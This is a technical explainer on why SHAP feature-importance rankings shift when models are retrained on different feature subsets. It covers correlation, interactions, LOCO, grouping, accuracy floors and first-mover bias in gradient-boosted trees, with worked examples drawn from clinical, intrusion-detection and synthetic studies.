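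*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) reports that in real wine-quality data, residual sugar and density rise together but have opposite effects on quality, which cancel out unless a model has both features. *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025), which predicts an electronic property of materials, reports that the top of its SHAP ranking differed between a model with 18 features and one with 11. It attributes this to highly correlated features that inflated each other's scores, and recommends removing such features before using SHAP to get a true picture of each feature's contribution. The smaller model is easier to read, but its ranking is not necessarily truer, because a remaining feature may also get credit for one that was dropped.

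### When removal leaves the order unchanged

In one situation the order of the remaining features cannot change, apart from errors of estimation. The features have to be independent, and the best model has to be additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions, one per feature:

$$f(X) = g_1(X_1) + g_2(X_2) + \dots + g_d(X_d)$$

If a developer drops feature $j$, the best new model replaces $g_j(X_j)$ with its average, a constant. Every other function stays the same, and so do the remaining features' SHAP values, because each depends only on its own feature. König and colleagues prove that the features' separate contributions to accuracy also add up exactly. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) note in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* that several common definitions of importance agree only in very special cases such as this one.

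A stable ranking across feature subsets is therefore weak evidence about a model if its features are nearly independent and their effects simply add up, since the arithmetic guarantees it. With correlated features, some change is normal, so it helps to check the aggregate SHAP values as well as the ranks. In the three-feature example, $X_3$ falls from first to second although its SHAP value stays at 0.96, and only the feature correlated with the missing one changes in value. Correlation could not explain a large change in an unrelated feature's SHAP value, and the developer would have to look for an interaction or an unstable model.

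An interaction means that the effect of one feature depends on another, and it can change the ranking even when all features are independent. Take standard normal features again, this time with

$$Y = X_1 X_2 + 0.3\,X_3 + \text{noise}$$

SHAP divides the product equally between $X_1$ and $X_2$, which gives each an aggregate value of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for $X_3$. A high $X_2$ raises $Y$ when $X_1$ is positive and lowers it when $X_1$ is negative. Without $X_1$, the retrained model has no information about that sign, so $X_2$ doesn't help it predict $Y$. The SHAP value of $X_2$ falls to zero, and $X_3$ moves from last to first.

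The drop in accuracy is a clear warning here, because the smaller model loses 92% of the explainable variance. A rule to compare only models of similar accuracy would exclude it, but would keep all three models in the correlated example. The complete loss also depends on the features having a mean of zero. If $X_1$ averaged 2, a model without it would still predict $2X_2$.

### Measuring the loss from leaving a feature out

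Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, measures how much worse predictions become when developers drop a feature and retrain. (A covariate is another name for a feature.) Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it as

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \mu(X))^2\bigr]$$

where $\mu$ is the best prediction from all features and $\mu_{-j}$ the best one without feature $j$. In the three-feature example, LOCO is 0.36 for $X_1$, 0.23 for $X_2$ and 1.44 for $X_3$. Leaving out $X_1$ and $X_2$ together costs 2.92, about five times the sum of their separate scores. Interactions have the opposite effect. In the product example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have a LOCO of 1, although the product contributes only 1 to the variance in total.

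König and colleagues split LOCO into what a feature predicts alone, what it adds through interactions, and what it shares with other features through correlation. For $X_1$ in the three-feature example,

$$\text{LOCO}_1 = \underbrace{2.69}_{\text{alone}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{interaction}} - \underbrace{2.33}_{\text{correlation}} = 0.36$$

For a factor in the product example, the same sum is 0 + 1 − 0. In data on California house prices, latitude and longitude had the highest LOCO scores, mostly because of interactions, since the two together give an exact location. Proximity to the ocean was useful alone but scored low because the other features could replace it. Interaction and correlation can also cancel out, so that every subset of features has the same accuracy as it would if the features were independent and additive.

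LOCO and SHAP are more informative together. If a feature has a high aggregate SHAP value but a LOCO value near zero, the model uses it but could perform about as well without it, so other features should rise in the SHAP ranking when developers remove it and retrain. If both values are high, the feature has no good substitute.

Verdinelli and Wasserman compare LOCO with a Shapley measure that divides up explained variance instead of a single prediction. It averages the gain in accuracy from adding a feature to every possible subset of the others, using the best model for each subset. They use the outcome

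$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \text{noise}$$

in which every feature has a variance of 1, and ask how important $X_1$ is in four cases:

| Case | What affects the outcome | Features | LOCO of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only $X_1$ | Independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| 2 | Only $X_1$ | Identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| 3 | All except $X_1$ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
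| 4 | All except $X_1$ | Identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

(For the last entry, Verdinelli and Wasserman print $\gamma^2 d^2$, but the $d$ equal shares have to add up to the explained variance, which is $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$.)

With independent features, Shapley values and LOCO both give the expected answer. With ten identical features, where each feature that has an effect has a coefficient of 1, the Shapley value of $X_1$ is 0.1 when it is the only feature with an effect (case 2) and 8.1 when it has no effect (case 4). LOCO is zero in both cases because any other column can replace $X_1$. This is correct as a measure of lost accuracy, but Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that users will conclude that the outcome does not depend on $X_1$ in case 2.

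Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In the three-feature example, this gives 1.00, 0.64 and 1.44, the squares of the coefficients, which rank the features in the same order as interventional SHAP on the full model. It does not help with identical features, because it divides zero by zero. They think it makes sense to say that the feature's importance cannot be estimated in that case.

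Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that correlation does not always distort the scores. The number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry much of the same information, so someone who wants to know what each adds may well want a lower score for both. Ordinary LOCO is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to drop a column, but the wrong one for finding out whether the current model uses that column.

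LOCO normally requires training a new model for every feature, and *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) advises also leaving out whole groups when features depend on each other. Tabular foundation models need less computation for this because they take the training table as an input each time they predict. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) could therefore "retrain" one such model without a feature by running it again without that feature's column.

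Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well LOCO recovers the true ranking in 48 simulated settings. For outcomes made up entirely of interactions, the average rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.73 to 0.75 for two tabular foundation models and 0.65 to 0.71 for three kinds of boosted trees. So even with a good model, some reordering in a real comparison will come from estimation error.

### How the two versions of SHAP share credit

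Conditional SHAP can credit a feature the model does not use, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues demonstrated with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its interventional SHAP value was zero. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit, and the other features' shares became relatively smaller.

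In the three-feature example, conditional SHAP brings the two correlated features closer together:

| Model and method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, interventional | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| All features, conditional | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Trained without $X_2$, either method | 1.31 | – | 0.96 |
| Trained without $X_2$, conditional, with $X_2$ still sharing credit | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

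Conditional SHAP doesn't prevent the swap if the removed feature, $X_2$, is also left out of the explanation. If $X_2$ is included, it takes enough credit from $X_1$ to keep $X_3$ just ahead of $X_1$. The order of $X_1$ and $X_3$ therefore depends on which features the developer includes in the explanation, even though the model is the same.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, make a similar point about duplicate columns. Their formulas can be applied to the loan applicant from the first section, whose SHAP values were 0.25 for debt and 0.15 for income. If the table contains an exact copy of the debt column, conditional SHAP gives debt and its copy

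$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.50-0.30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.70-0.40) = 0.12$$

each, and income gets the remaining 0.17. Income now ranks first, although the prediction has not changed. Adding the two debt values together gives 0.23, which puts debt back in first place but is still not the original 0.25.

Researchers disagree about whether interventional or conditional SHAP is better. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional SHAP for almost all uses because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional SHAP for risk management because the interventional version tests the model on combinations of values that never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a table in which one column is the product of two others. Interventional SHAP changes the columns separately, so it gives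 the model rows that break this rule. The model has learned little about how to handle such rows.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose, and their two experiments support this. In the first, they used a loan model and set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

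Interventional SHAP is the better choice for checking whether two models use the same columns, but developers should expect its ranking to change when they remove a correlated feature. To check whether the models use the same information, they can use conditional SHAP or group correlated features. Grouping is usually easier because it does not require modeling how all the features depend on each other.

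### Grouping correlated features

SHAP values are additive, so developers can score a group of features without retraining the model. For each case, they add the SHAP values of the group's members, and only then drop the sign and take the mean:

$$\text{aggregate value of group } G = \text{mean of } \Bigl|\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i\Bigr|$$

In the three-feature example, the combined contribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $1.0X_1 + 0.8X_2$. Its variance is 1.0 + 0.64 + 1.28 = 2.92 and its standard deviation 1.71, so the group's aggregate SHAP value is 0.798 × 1.71 = 1.36. The group leads in the full model and stays ahead when either member is missing:

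| Features in the model | Group of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| Without $X_2$ | 1.31 | 0.96 |
| Without $X_1$ | 1.28 | 0.96 |

The order of the steps matters. Adding the two aggregate values gives 0.80 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is slightly too high. The error is much larger when the two effects oppose each other. If the coefficient of $X_2$ is −0.8, the sum is still 1.44, but the group's real value is only 0.48 because the two contributions mostly cancel in each case. $X_3$ then ranks first in all three models.

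*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) measures importance by the variance of SHAP values instead of their mean absolute value. The group's score is the sum of the two features' variances plus twice the covariance between their SHAP values. In the original example it is 2.92, more than the separate scores of 1.00 and 0.64 combined. With mean absolute values, a group cannot score more than the sum of its members' scores.

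Adding up the SHAP values of the features in a group does not always give the same result as computing one SHAP value for the whole group. In simulations in *groupShapley* (2021), the two results often differed when features in different groups were correlated or when the model was not additive. Groups should therefore be as independent of each other as possible, which is difficult when the first feature is correlated with the second, the second with the third, and so on.

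Sharma and colleagues got the best results when they grouped features at a correlation threshold of about 0.7, and much lower thresholds made their estimates considerably worse. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, repeatedly adding the one most correlated with the group, and recalculating LOCO each time. In the three-feature example, LOCO rises from 0.36 for $X_1$ alone to 2.92 when $X_2$ is added to the group, because a model retrained without only one of them can use the other to compensate.

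A large group can also rank highly just because it has many members. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) point out that features which rank low individually may reach the top ten together. That can be a real finding, but it means developers should choose the groups before comparing models and use the same ones throughout. Grouping by correlation does not account for interactions. In the product example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so no correlation threshold would group them, and removing either one would still erase the other's effect.

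## Which feature subsets to compare, and what such comparisons have found

Removing features can reorder a SHAP ranking even when nothing is wrong with the model, so developers should write down how they expect the ranking to change before they train on a feature subset. Otherwise almost any result can look reasonable afterwards. To choose subsets, they can drop one feature, a correlated group or everything from one source, keep only the top-ranked features, or draw subsets at random. The model must be retrained on each subset, since blanking out a column in the input to a trained model is a different test.

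### Changing only the features

If developers change the features and the model class at the same time, they cannot tell which change moved the ranking. In the freight study, agreement between different kinds of model was low even though they all had the same features, and Balfaqih and Arief got a top-five similarity of only 0.38 from retraining a basic neural network. If a developer compares gradient boosting on all 47 features with a neural network on 30 of them and gets a similarity of 0.4, the missing features may not have affected that result at all.

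Removing a feature also increases error much more for some model classes than for others. In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) constructed an outcome that was the sum of two highly correlated features, one linear and one exponential. Linear regression predicted the outcome perfectly from both features, but its mean squared error rose to 0.53 with the linear feature alone and to 69.8 with the exponential one alone. A random forest's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.62 in all three cases.

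Developers can separate the effects of model class and feature subset by training every class on every subset, then comparing subsets within a class and classes within a subset. Hernandez, Ramon-Julvez and Ferraz (2022), in *Explainable AI toward understanding the performance of the top three TADPOLE Challenge*, did this for forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, with three kinds of model and five feature sets, and trained each combination ten times. Changes in model settings can also affect the comparison. One setting of their support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between groups) depended on the number of features, so it changed whenever they removed some. Developers can hold such settings constant at first, and retune a reduced model only if its accuracy falls too far.

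### Dropping one feature

Dropping one feature shows whether the model has a substitute for it. If the feature has a close correlate, the correlate should rise in the importance ranking, and features unrelated to either should keep their order. A jump by an unrelated feature needs an explanation.

In *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease*, the top SHAP feature in three of the four models (logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine) was eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. After the researchers removed eGFR and retrained the models, blood creatinine ranked first in all three, and the rankings of the other features stayed stable. A developer should have predicted that creatinine would replace eGFR, because laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex.

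The same example shows the weakness of this design. The retrained models still had most of the information in eGFR, so the test reveals little about how much they depend on kidney function. Leakage can survive in the same way. A hospital model retrained without the do-not-resuscitate code still has the code for palliative care, and may predict deaths nearly as well by relying on the same leakage.

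It makes sense to drop the top few features in the ranking one by one, along with any that the developers doubt, such as a column that staff sometimes fill in late. Dropping a feature near the bottom is usually a wasted test, since little should change.

### Dropping a correlated group

When developers remove a whole group of correlated features, the model can't substitute one member of the group for another. If the group is independent of the remaining features and does not interact with them, the remaining features' aggregate SHAP values should stay about the same, and accuracy should fall by whatever the group contributed. If the aggregate SHAP value of a remaining feature rises a lot, the developers probably defined the group too narrowly.

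Developers can also keep one member of each group. Its value should rise to roughly that of the whole group, and repeated training runs should agree more often because fewer features can receive the same credit. Caraker and colleagues found that pairs of features that swapped places under SHAP tended to swap under other importance methods too. They attribute the swaps to collinearity rather than to SHAP, which suggests that removing redundant features would help more than replacing SHAP.

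Dietz and colleagues tested the effect of reducing the number of features in models that detect attacks on computer networks. They used six strategies to choose ten features, added a random choice and the full set for comparison, and retrained a random forest and a neural network on each set. They then measured the agreement between SHAP and LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. They therefore tested whether two explanation methods agree about the same model, and did not compare SHAP rankings between subsets.

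On synthetic data, the results depended on the kind of surplus features the researchers added. When these were exact copies, clustering correlated features and keeping one from each cluster worked best. A simpler strategy, which scored each feature separately, could fill its ten places with copies of the same feature, and agreement was lower than with no selection. When the surplus features were pure noise, clustering did worse than no selection, apparently because it kept some of the noise.

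On three real datasets, feature selection raised agreement only modestly and sometimes reduced it. In one case, the strategy that raised agreement most cut about 70 features to ten but also lowered the neural network's performance by about 5%. Correlated features are not necessarily redundant, as the linear regression with an error of 69.8 shows, so developers should check how much accuracy they lose by removing them.

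### Dropping everything from one source

One option is to drop all the features from a single source, such as a laboratory, questionnaire, scanner or outside database. This requires no correlation threshold and imitates a situation that can occur in practice, such as a hospital without the scanner. If different sources measure the same thing, dropping the top-ranked source should move the next-best one to the top of the ranking.

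This happened in the Alzheimer's study. Hernandez and colleagues used 1,818 features to predict whether a patient would be cognitively normal, be mildly impaired or have Alzheimer's disease. They first removed the patient's latest diagnosis. They then also removed one of three other groups of features: the tests clinicians use to make that diagnosis, all cognitive tests, or all brain images. The table shows the retrained models' AUC on later visits, which is the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of patients from different groups. Guessing would score 0.5.

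| Features removed | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.894 | 0.845 |
| Diagnosis | 0.897 | 0.880 | 0.839 |
| Diagnosis and the tests used to make it | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.830 |
| Diagnosis and all cognitive tests | 0.732 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| Diagnosis and all brain images | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.877 |

With all features included, the diagnosis ranked first under SHAP in every kind of model. Without the diagnosis, the tests it was based on ranked highest. When those tests were also removed, a questionnaire about everyday activities ranked first in the two tree-based models. Brain measurements ranked higher once all cognitive tests were removed, and the hippocampus and the entorhinal region, which the disease is known to affect, then ranked high in both tree-based models. Each change makes sense because all of these features track the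 same decline.

The study also shows that a feature's apparent importance can easily depend on the feature set. An analysis of all the entries in the original forecasting competition had linked amyloid beta, a protein in spinal fluid, to the best accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues found it among the top features only after removing the diagnosis and either the cognitive tests or the images. They suggest that it looked important in the competition because many entrants had used partial feature sets.

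Hernandez and colleagues compared the rankings by eye and did not calculate a similarity score between feature sets. They also counted how often each feature reached the top 25 over the ten runs. With all features included, about half of the top 25 were consistent across runs for gradient boosting, but only a quarter were for the support vector machine. The rankings would therefore have differed somewhat even if no features had been removed.

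Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, compared feature sets on four collections of network traffic. They retrained two kinds of tree-based model on conventional features (such as packet counts), on 7 to 12 mostly entropy-based features that describe how varied the traffic is, and on both together. On traffic from 2017, gradient boosting reached an F1 score of 0.999 with the conventional features, 0.965 with the entropy features and 0.999 with both. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found.)

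Bouke and colleagues calculated the entropy features from the same traffic statistics that underlie the conventional features, so adding them should shift some SHAP credit away from the conventional ones. In the combined 2017 model, an entropy feature ranked first among all 90 features, although adding the entropy features had not improved the score.

Bouke and colleagues compared SHAP rankings between training samples, but not between feature sets. They trained the combined model on different parts of the data and report rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 on three of the collections. These correlations are evidence that the ranking survives a change of training sample, but they don't show whether it survives a change of features. The conventional and combined models could be compared in this way because they share all the conventional features, whereas the conventional and entropy-only models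 have no features in common.

### Keeping only the top-ranked features

A model with fewer inputs is cheaper to run and easier to explain, so developers often want to know whether the top features are enough. A useful consistency check is whether those features keep their SHAP ranking in the smaller model. They should gain SHAP value when developers drop features correlated with them, and the strongest should usually still rank highest.

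Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, trained four classifiers to predict whether a drilling site would contain oil or gas. They trained each one on all 35 features and again on seven high-level ones. Their aim was to test whether features that SHAP ranks highly are necessary and sufficient for a prediction, but they also counted how often each of the seven ranked near the top in 101 test cases. The same feature, apparently a calibrated estimate of the chance of success, came first most often in all eight models:

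| Model | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, seven features | Cases where it ranked first, all features | Cases where it ranked first, seven features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.3% | 71.3% | 56 | 90 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.3% | 74.3% | 71 | 74 |
| Random forest | 75.2% | 72.3% | 55 | 71 |
| Weighted vote of the three | 73.3% | 74.3% | 76 | 79 |

Accuracy differed by at most three of the 101 cases. Explanations changed most for logistic regression. With all features, a feature outside the seven ranked first in 45 cases, so one of the seven had to take its place in the seven-feature model. In the other three models, the three features that most often ranked in a case's top two stayed the same, in the same order.

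Some of the changes occur simply because a smaller model has fewer features to rank. One of the seven features never reached the top five in the full logistic regression but did so in 96 cases in the smaller one. A random ranking of seven features would put any given feature in the top five in about 72 cases.

Chowdhury and colleagues picked the seven features because they were high-level. When developers instead pick features by SHAP, the comparison becomes circular. If they keep the top five and retrain, the new top five must be the same features, so the Jaccard similarity is 1 whatever the model has learned. If they keep the top ten, the two top-five sets can differ, but both still come from the ten features that SHAP ranked highest in the first model.

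The comparison can also be circular if developers select features and retrain on the same rows. A feature may rank highly only because of an accidental pattern in those rows, and the new model will probably learn the same pattern. Developers can avoid this by selecting features on one part of the data and comparing rankings from models trained on another. The shuffled-label baseline also reveals the problem if developers repeat the selection for every shuffle.

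*Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* tested whether the same predictors would emerge from a smaller set of features. It selected that set with LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak features, so SHAP did not choose the features it later ranked. The study ran LASSO on 100 random subsamples of each training set and kept the features chosen at least 60% of the time. This is only a partial precaution, because the selection still used outcomes from the training rows, and an accidental pattern in those rows could have influenced both the selection and the SHAP ranks.

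Another approach is to test whether features chosen using one model are useful to a different kind of model. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), researchers ranked biological molecules by their SHAP values in a neural network, then trained random forests on the top 75%, 50%, 25% and 10%. They compared each forest with one trained on every molecule, so that the change of model class would not distort the results. This tests whether the selected molecules carry enough information to predict well, which they could do even if the two kinds of model ranked them completely differently.

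### Keeping accuracy is not keeping the ranking

Several clinical papers retrain a model on its top SHAP features and report only that it still predicts well. Gao, Gu and colleagues (*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning–based model*, 2026) predicted infections with drug-resistant *Acinetobacter baumannii* bacteria in 2,195 intensive-care patients. Their best model had an AUC of 0.867 with 19 features, 0.869 with the top ten and 0.867 with the top five. They reported SHAP values only for the 19-feature model, so readers cannot tell whether the smaller models used the features in the same way.

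*A machine learning-based model for assessing community-acquired pneumonia severity* reduced 24 features step by step to one, retraining each time, and compared the models on AUC. Gholampour, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable artificial intelligence framework for clinical decision support*, tested more variations of a model that predicts where stroke patients go after hospital. They retrained on SHAP-selected features, then added or removed single features, and called the selection robust if performance barely changed. But their subset combined the top 80% of 20 features for each of four outcomes, so it left out at most four features. Neither study compared SHAP ranks across its retrained models, although this would have taken little extra work once the models were trained.

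Comparing model performance is a poor substitute for comparing explanations, because different feature rankings can lead to similar performance. In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, researchers calculated SHAP values in two ways, removed features in order of importance and retrained the models. The two methods ranked features quite differently, but the retrained models had similar accuracy.

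A subset of the top-ranked features can still include some that reveal the outcome. In the *Acinetobacter* study, the top five included days on a ventilator, days with a central venous catheter and length of stay in intensive care. Infected patients had a median stay of 19 days, compared with 9 for the others. An infection can itself prolong a stay, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully establish the order of events for some variables. If the counts include days after the infection began, they partly reveal the outcome, and a five-feature model would score as well as the full model because it keeps that information. Dropping all the duration features would test this much better than dropping the 14 features outside the top five.

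### Random subsets

Random subsets can reveal dependencies that nobody thought to test. Developers draw many subsets of the same size, train a model on each, and compare how each pair of features ranks across the models trained on both. If features are independent and their effects add up, every pair should rank in the same order each time. If a pair swaps, developers can check which third feature tends to be missing from those models, which can also reveal interactions.

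The design needs many models. If each subset has $m$ of the $d$ features, the share of subsets that contain a given pair is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{d(d-1)}$$

A random subset of 10 out of 20 features has a 24% chance of including both features in a given pair, so 100 models trained on such subsets provide about 24 comparisons for each pair. Larger subsets provide more comparisons but leave out fewer features. With 14 out of 20 features, the chance doubles to 48%.

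Random subsets rarely remove a whole group of correlated features. When a random subset leaves out 10 of 20 features, it leaves out all four members of a correlated group only 4% of the time. In the other 96%, at least one member remains and can substitute for the others, so the models may look less dependent on that group than they are. Very small subsets don't solve this, because they leave few features to rank. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the correlation between SHAP rankings is undefined for one feature and, for two, shows only whether the rankings agree on which comes first.

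The other danger is that random subsets often leave out features that a good model needs. In one of the synthetic tests by Dietz and colleagues, SHAP and LIME agreed most on the order of the top features when subsets were chosen at random, but the models were far less accurate. The researchers suspect that these subsets often contained one useful feature and little else, which made it easy for the two methods to agree on the top feature.

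### The accuracy floor

Each reduced model therefore needs to reach a minimum accuracy before its ranking counts. Otherwise, developers may mistake a bad model's simplicity for consistency. In the Alzheimer's study, the support vector machine's top features were quite inconsistent when it used all the features. They became much more consistent when Hernandez and colleagues removed the diagnosis and cognitive tests, but the model's AUC fell to 0.721, below the 0.774 achieved by predicting that each patient's last diagnosis would stay the same. Removing the diagnosis and images also made the top features more consistent but raised the AUC to 0.877, so only the accuracy figures distinguish the two cases.

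A reduced model should beat such a simple rule and also come close to the full model. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting the risk of in-hospital death*, a study of patients with brain injuries, set a limit in advance on how far AUC could fall. Starting from 17 features, it removed the three weakest at a time, stopped when AUC fell significantly or by more than 2%, and ended with 11 features.

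Under a 2% limit, all three models in the Alzheimer's table would pass when the diagnosis is removed, whether or not the images are removed too. All three would fail without cognitive tests. If only the diagnosis and the tests behind it are removed, the support vector machine would pass, but the other two would fail.

The result also depends on which cases developers test the models on. On the same patients' earlier records, removing the diagnosis lowered the AUC of gradient boosting from 0.998 to 0.945, a fall of 5%, compared with 1% on later visits. The later visits are the better guide because they are closer to how a forecasting model would be used. In the intrusion study, the entropy features looked almost as good as the conventional ones when training and test traffic came from the same days. But when Bouke and colleagues trained gradient boosting on Monday to Thursday and tested it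 on Friday, its AUC was 0.844 with conventional features and 0.648 with entropy features.

The choice of score also affects how much accuracy a smaller feature subset appears to lose. On traffic from 2018, gradient boosting's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.731 with all features to 0.719 with the entropy features alone, but the share of attacks it detected fell from 44% to 38%.

Many of the clinical studies accept a smaller model if its AUC is not significantly lower. This is a weak standard because a small test set makes almost any loss look insignificant. In the *Acinetobacter* study, the random forest's AUC fell from 0.866 to 0.856 with five features, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.087). It is safer to choose the largest acceptable loss beforehand and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to stay within that limit.

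A model that falls below the performance floor can still be informative. The ankle study treats a drop in performance as a measure of the information lost with the missing predictors. If developers remove a feature because they suspect leakage, they should expect a large drop and should not restore the feature to raise the score. The appropriate floor for the new model is then the performance of a simple rule that uses only information available at the time of prediction, because the full model's accuracy was never achievable in use.

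## Why retrained models with equal accuracy rank features differently

Retraining a model on the same features can change how it ranks them, but only if something varies between runs. Caraker and colleagues tested this with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. When each tree used every row and column of the data, all 50 models produced identical rankings, whatever the random seed. A check that varies only the seed would show perfect agreement in that setup. When they kept the seed fixed and trained on 50 different samples of the rows, the order within 45 pairs of features became unstable.

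### How an early lead lasts in boosted trees

A boosted-tree model is a sequence of small trees. Each new tree fits the residuals, which are the errors that the earlier trees left, and each split uses the feature that reduces those errors most. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, describe what happens when two features, A and B, are highly correlated:

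1. Both features would reduce the errors by almost the same amount, so a small accident of the sample decides which one the first tree uses. Suppose it is A.
2. The first tree removes part of A's signal from the residuals. B carries nearly the same signal, so B becomes less useful too.
3. A keeps a slight advantage, and later trees tend to choose it again.
4. After many trees, A has most of the splits and most of the SHAP value, although B could have done the same job.

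They call this first-mover bias. A simplified calculation, with small linear steps instead of trees, shows why the lead can last. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and A's covariance with the outcome is higher than B's by a small amount $g$. A step of size $s$ on A lowers A's covariance with the residuals by $s$ and B's by $\rho s$. B therefore catches up when

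$$s = \frac{g}{1-\rho}$$

If $g$ is 0.02, A's coefficient reaches 0.04 before B gets any credit when the correlation is 0.5, and 0.40 when it is 0.95. In this version, each step that chooses A narrows its lead, but very slowly when the correlation is high. This effect is weaker than the self-reinforcing one that Caraker and colleagues describe, which they present as a hypothesis to test.

Their experiments support the prediction that longer sequences of trees concentrate credit. They simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the top feature's share of its group's importance rose steadily, but the share stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees. Training a bigger model is therefore a poor way to make rankings more reproducible. A single model with about 15,000 trees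 had the least reproducible rankings of all the methods they tried, with a stability score of 0.938, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model and about 0.977 for averages of independent models.

### Why no ranking can suit every model

Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of collinear features cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
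- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives $j$ more importance and another that gives $k$ more. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it must keep that order for every model. But some model gives $k$ more importance, and a ranking faithful to that model must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction.

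The argument is short because its premise already includes the disagreement, so its practical relevance depends on whether that premise holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does when two features play exactly the same role in the data. Swapping the two features inside a trained model then gives a second model that has the same expected error but ranks them in the opposite order. If training treats the features alike, each order should come up half the time, provided that exact ties have zero probability, for which they give only an informal argument. Real features rarely play exactly the same role, and the theorem does not apply to a pair that every retrained model ranks the same way.

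Their other results need more assumptions, which they state as axioms:

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | The Rashomon property only |
| Boosted trees have this problem | Four axioms about which feature can come first and how many splits each feature gets |
| The size of the imbalance between two features | Nine axioms, including that importance is proportional to the number of splits |
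| How averaged rankings converge | All sixteen axioms |

Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, confirmed that the conclusions follow from the axioms. It cannot test whether the axioms describe real boosted trees.

Conditional SHAP does not make the ranking stable if two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles, because the same swapping argument applies. The ranking becomes stable if their effects differ enough, but it is unclear how large the difference must be. With a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, the flip rate was 48% in one of the paper's experiments and zero in another.

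### How uneven the credit becomes

One of the axioms gives the number of splits each feature receives. If a model has $T$ trees with one split each, and two correlated features compete for them, the feature that comes first gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and the other gets $(1-\rho^2)\,T/(2-\rho^2)$. With 100 trees, that is 57 against 43 at a correlation of 0.5, and 84 against 16 at 0.9. If importance is proportional to splits, the ratio of the two features' importance is

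$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

which is 1/0.75 = 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1/0.19 = 5.26 at 0.9. Caraker and colleagues compared this with the split counts of real XGBoost models on simulated data:

| | Ratio at ρ = 0.5 | Ratio at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.99 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 |

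The formula greatly overstates the imbalance at high correlation, partly because a single split cannot capture all of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, the best split captures 2/π of the signal, or about 64%. Adjusting the formula to $1/(1-0.64\rho^2)$ lowers the prediction at a correlation of 0.9 to about 2.1. The adjusted formula fits trees with one split fairly well, but at depth 3 the ratio hardly depends on the correlation. Importance per split also varied considerably between features, so the formula is at best a rough guide to how serious the problem is.

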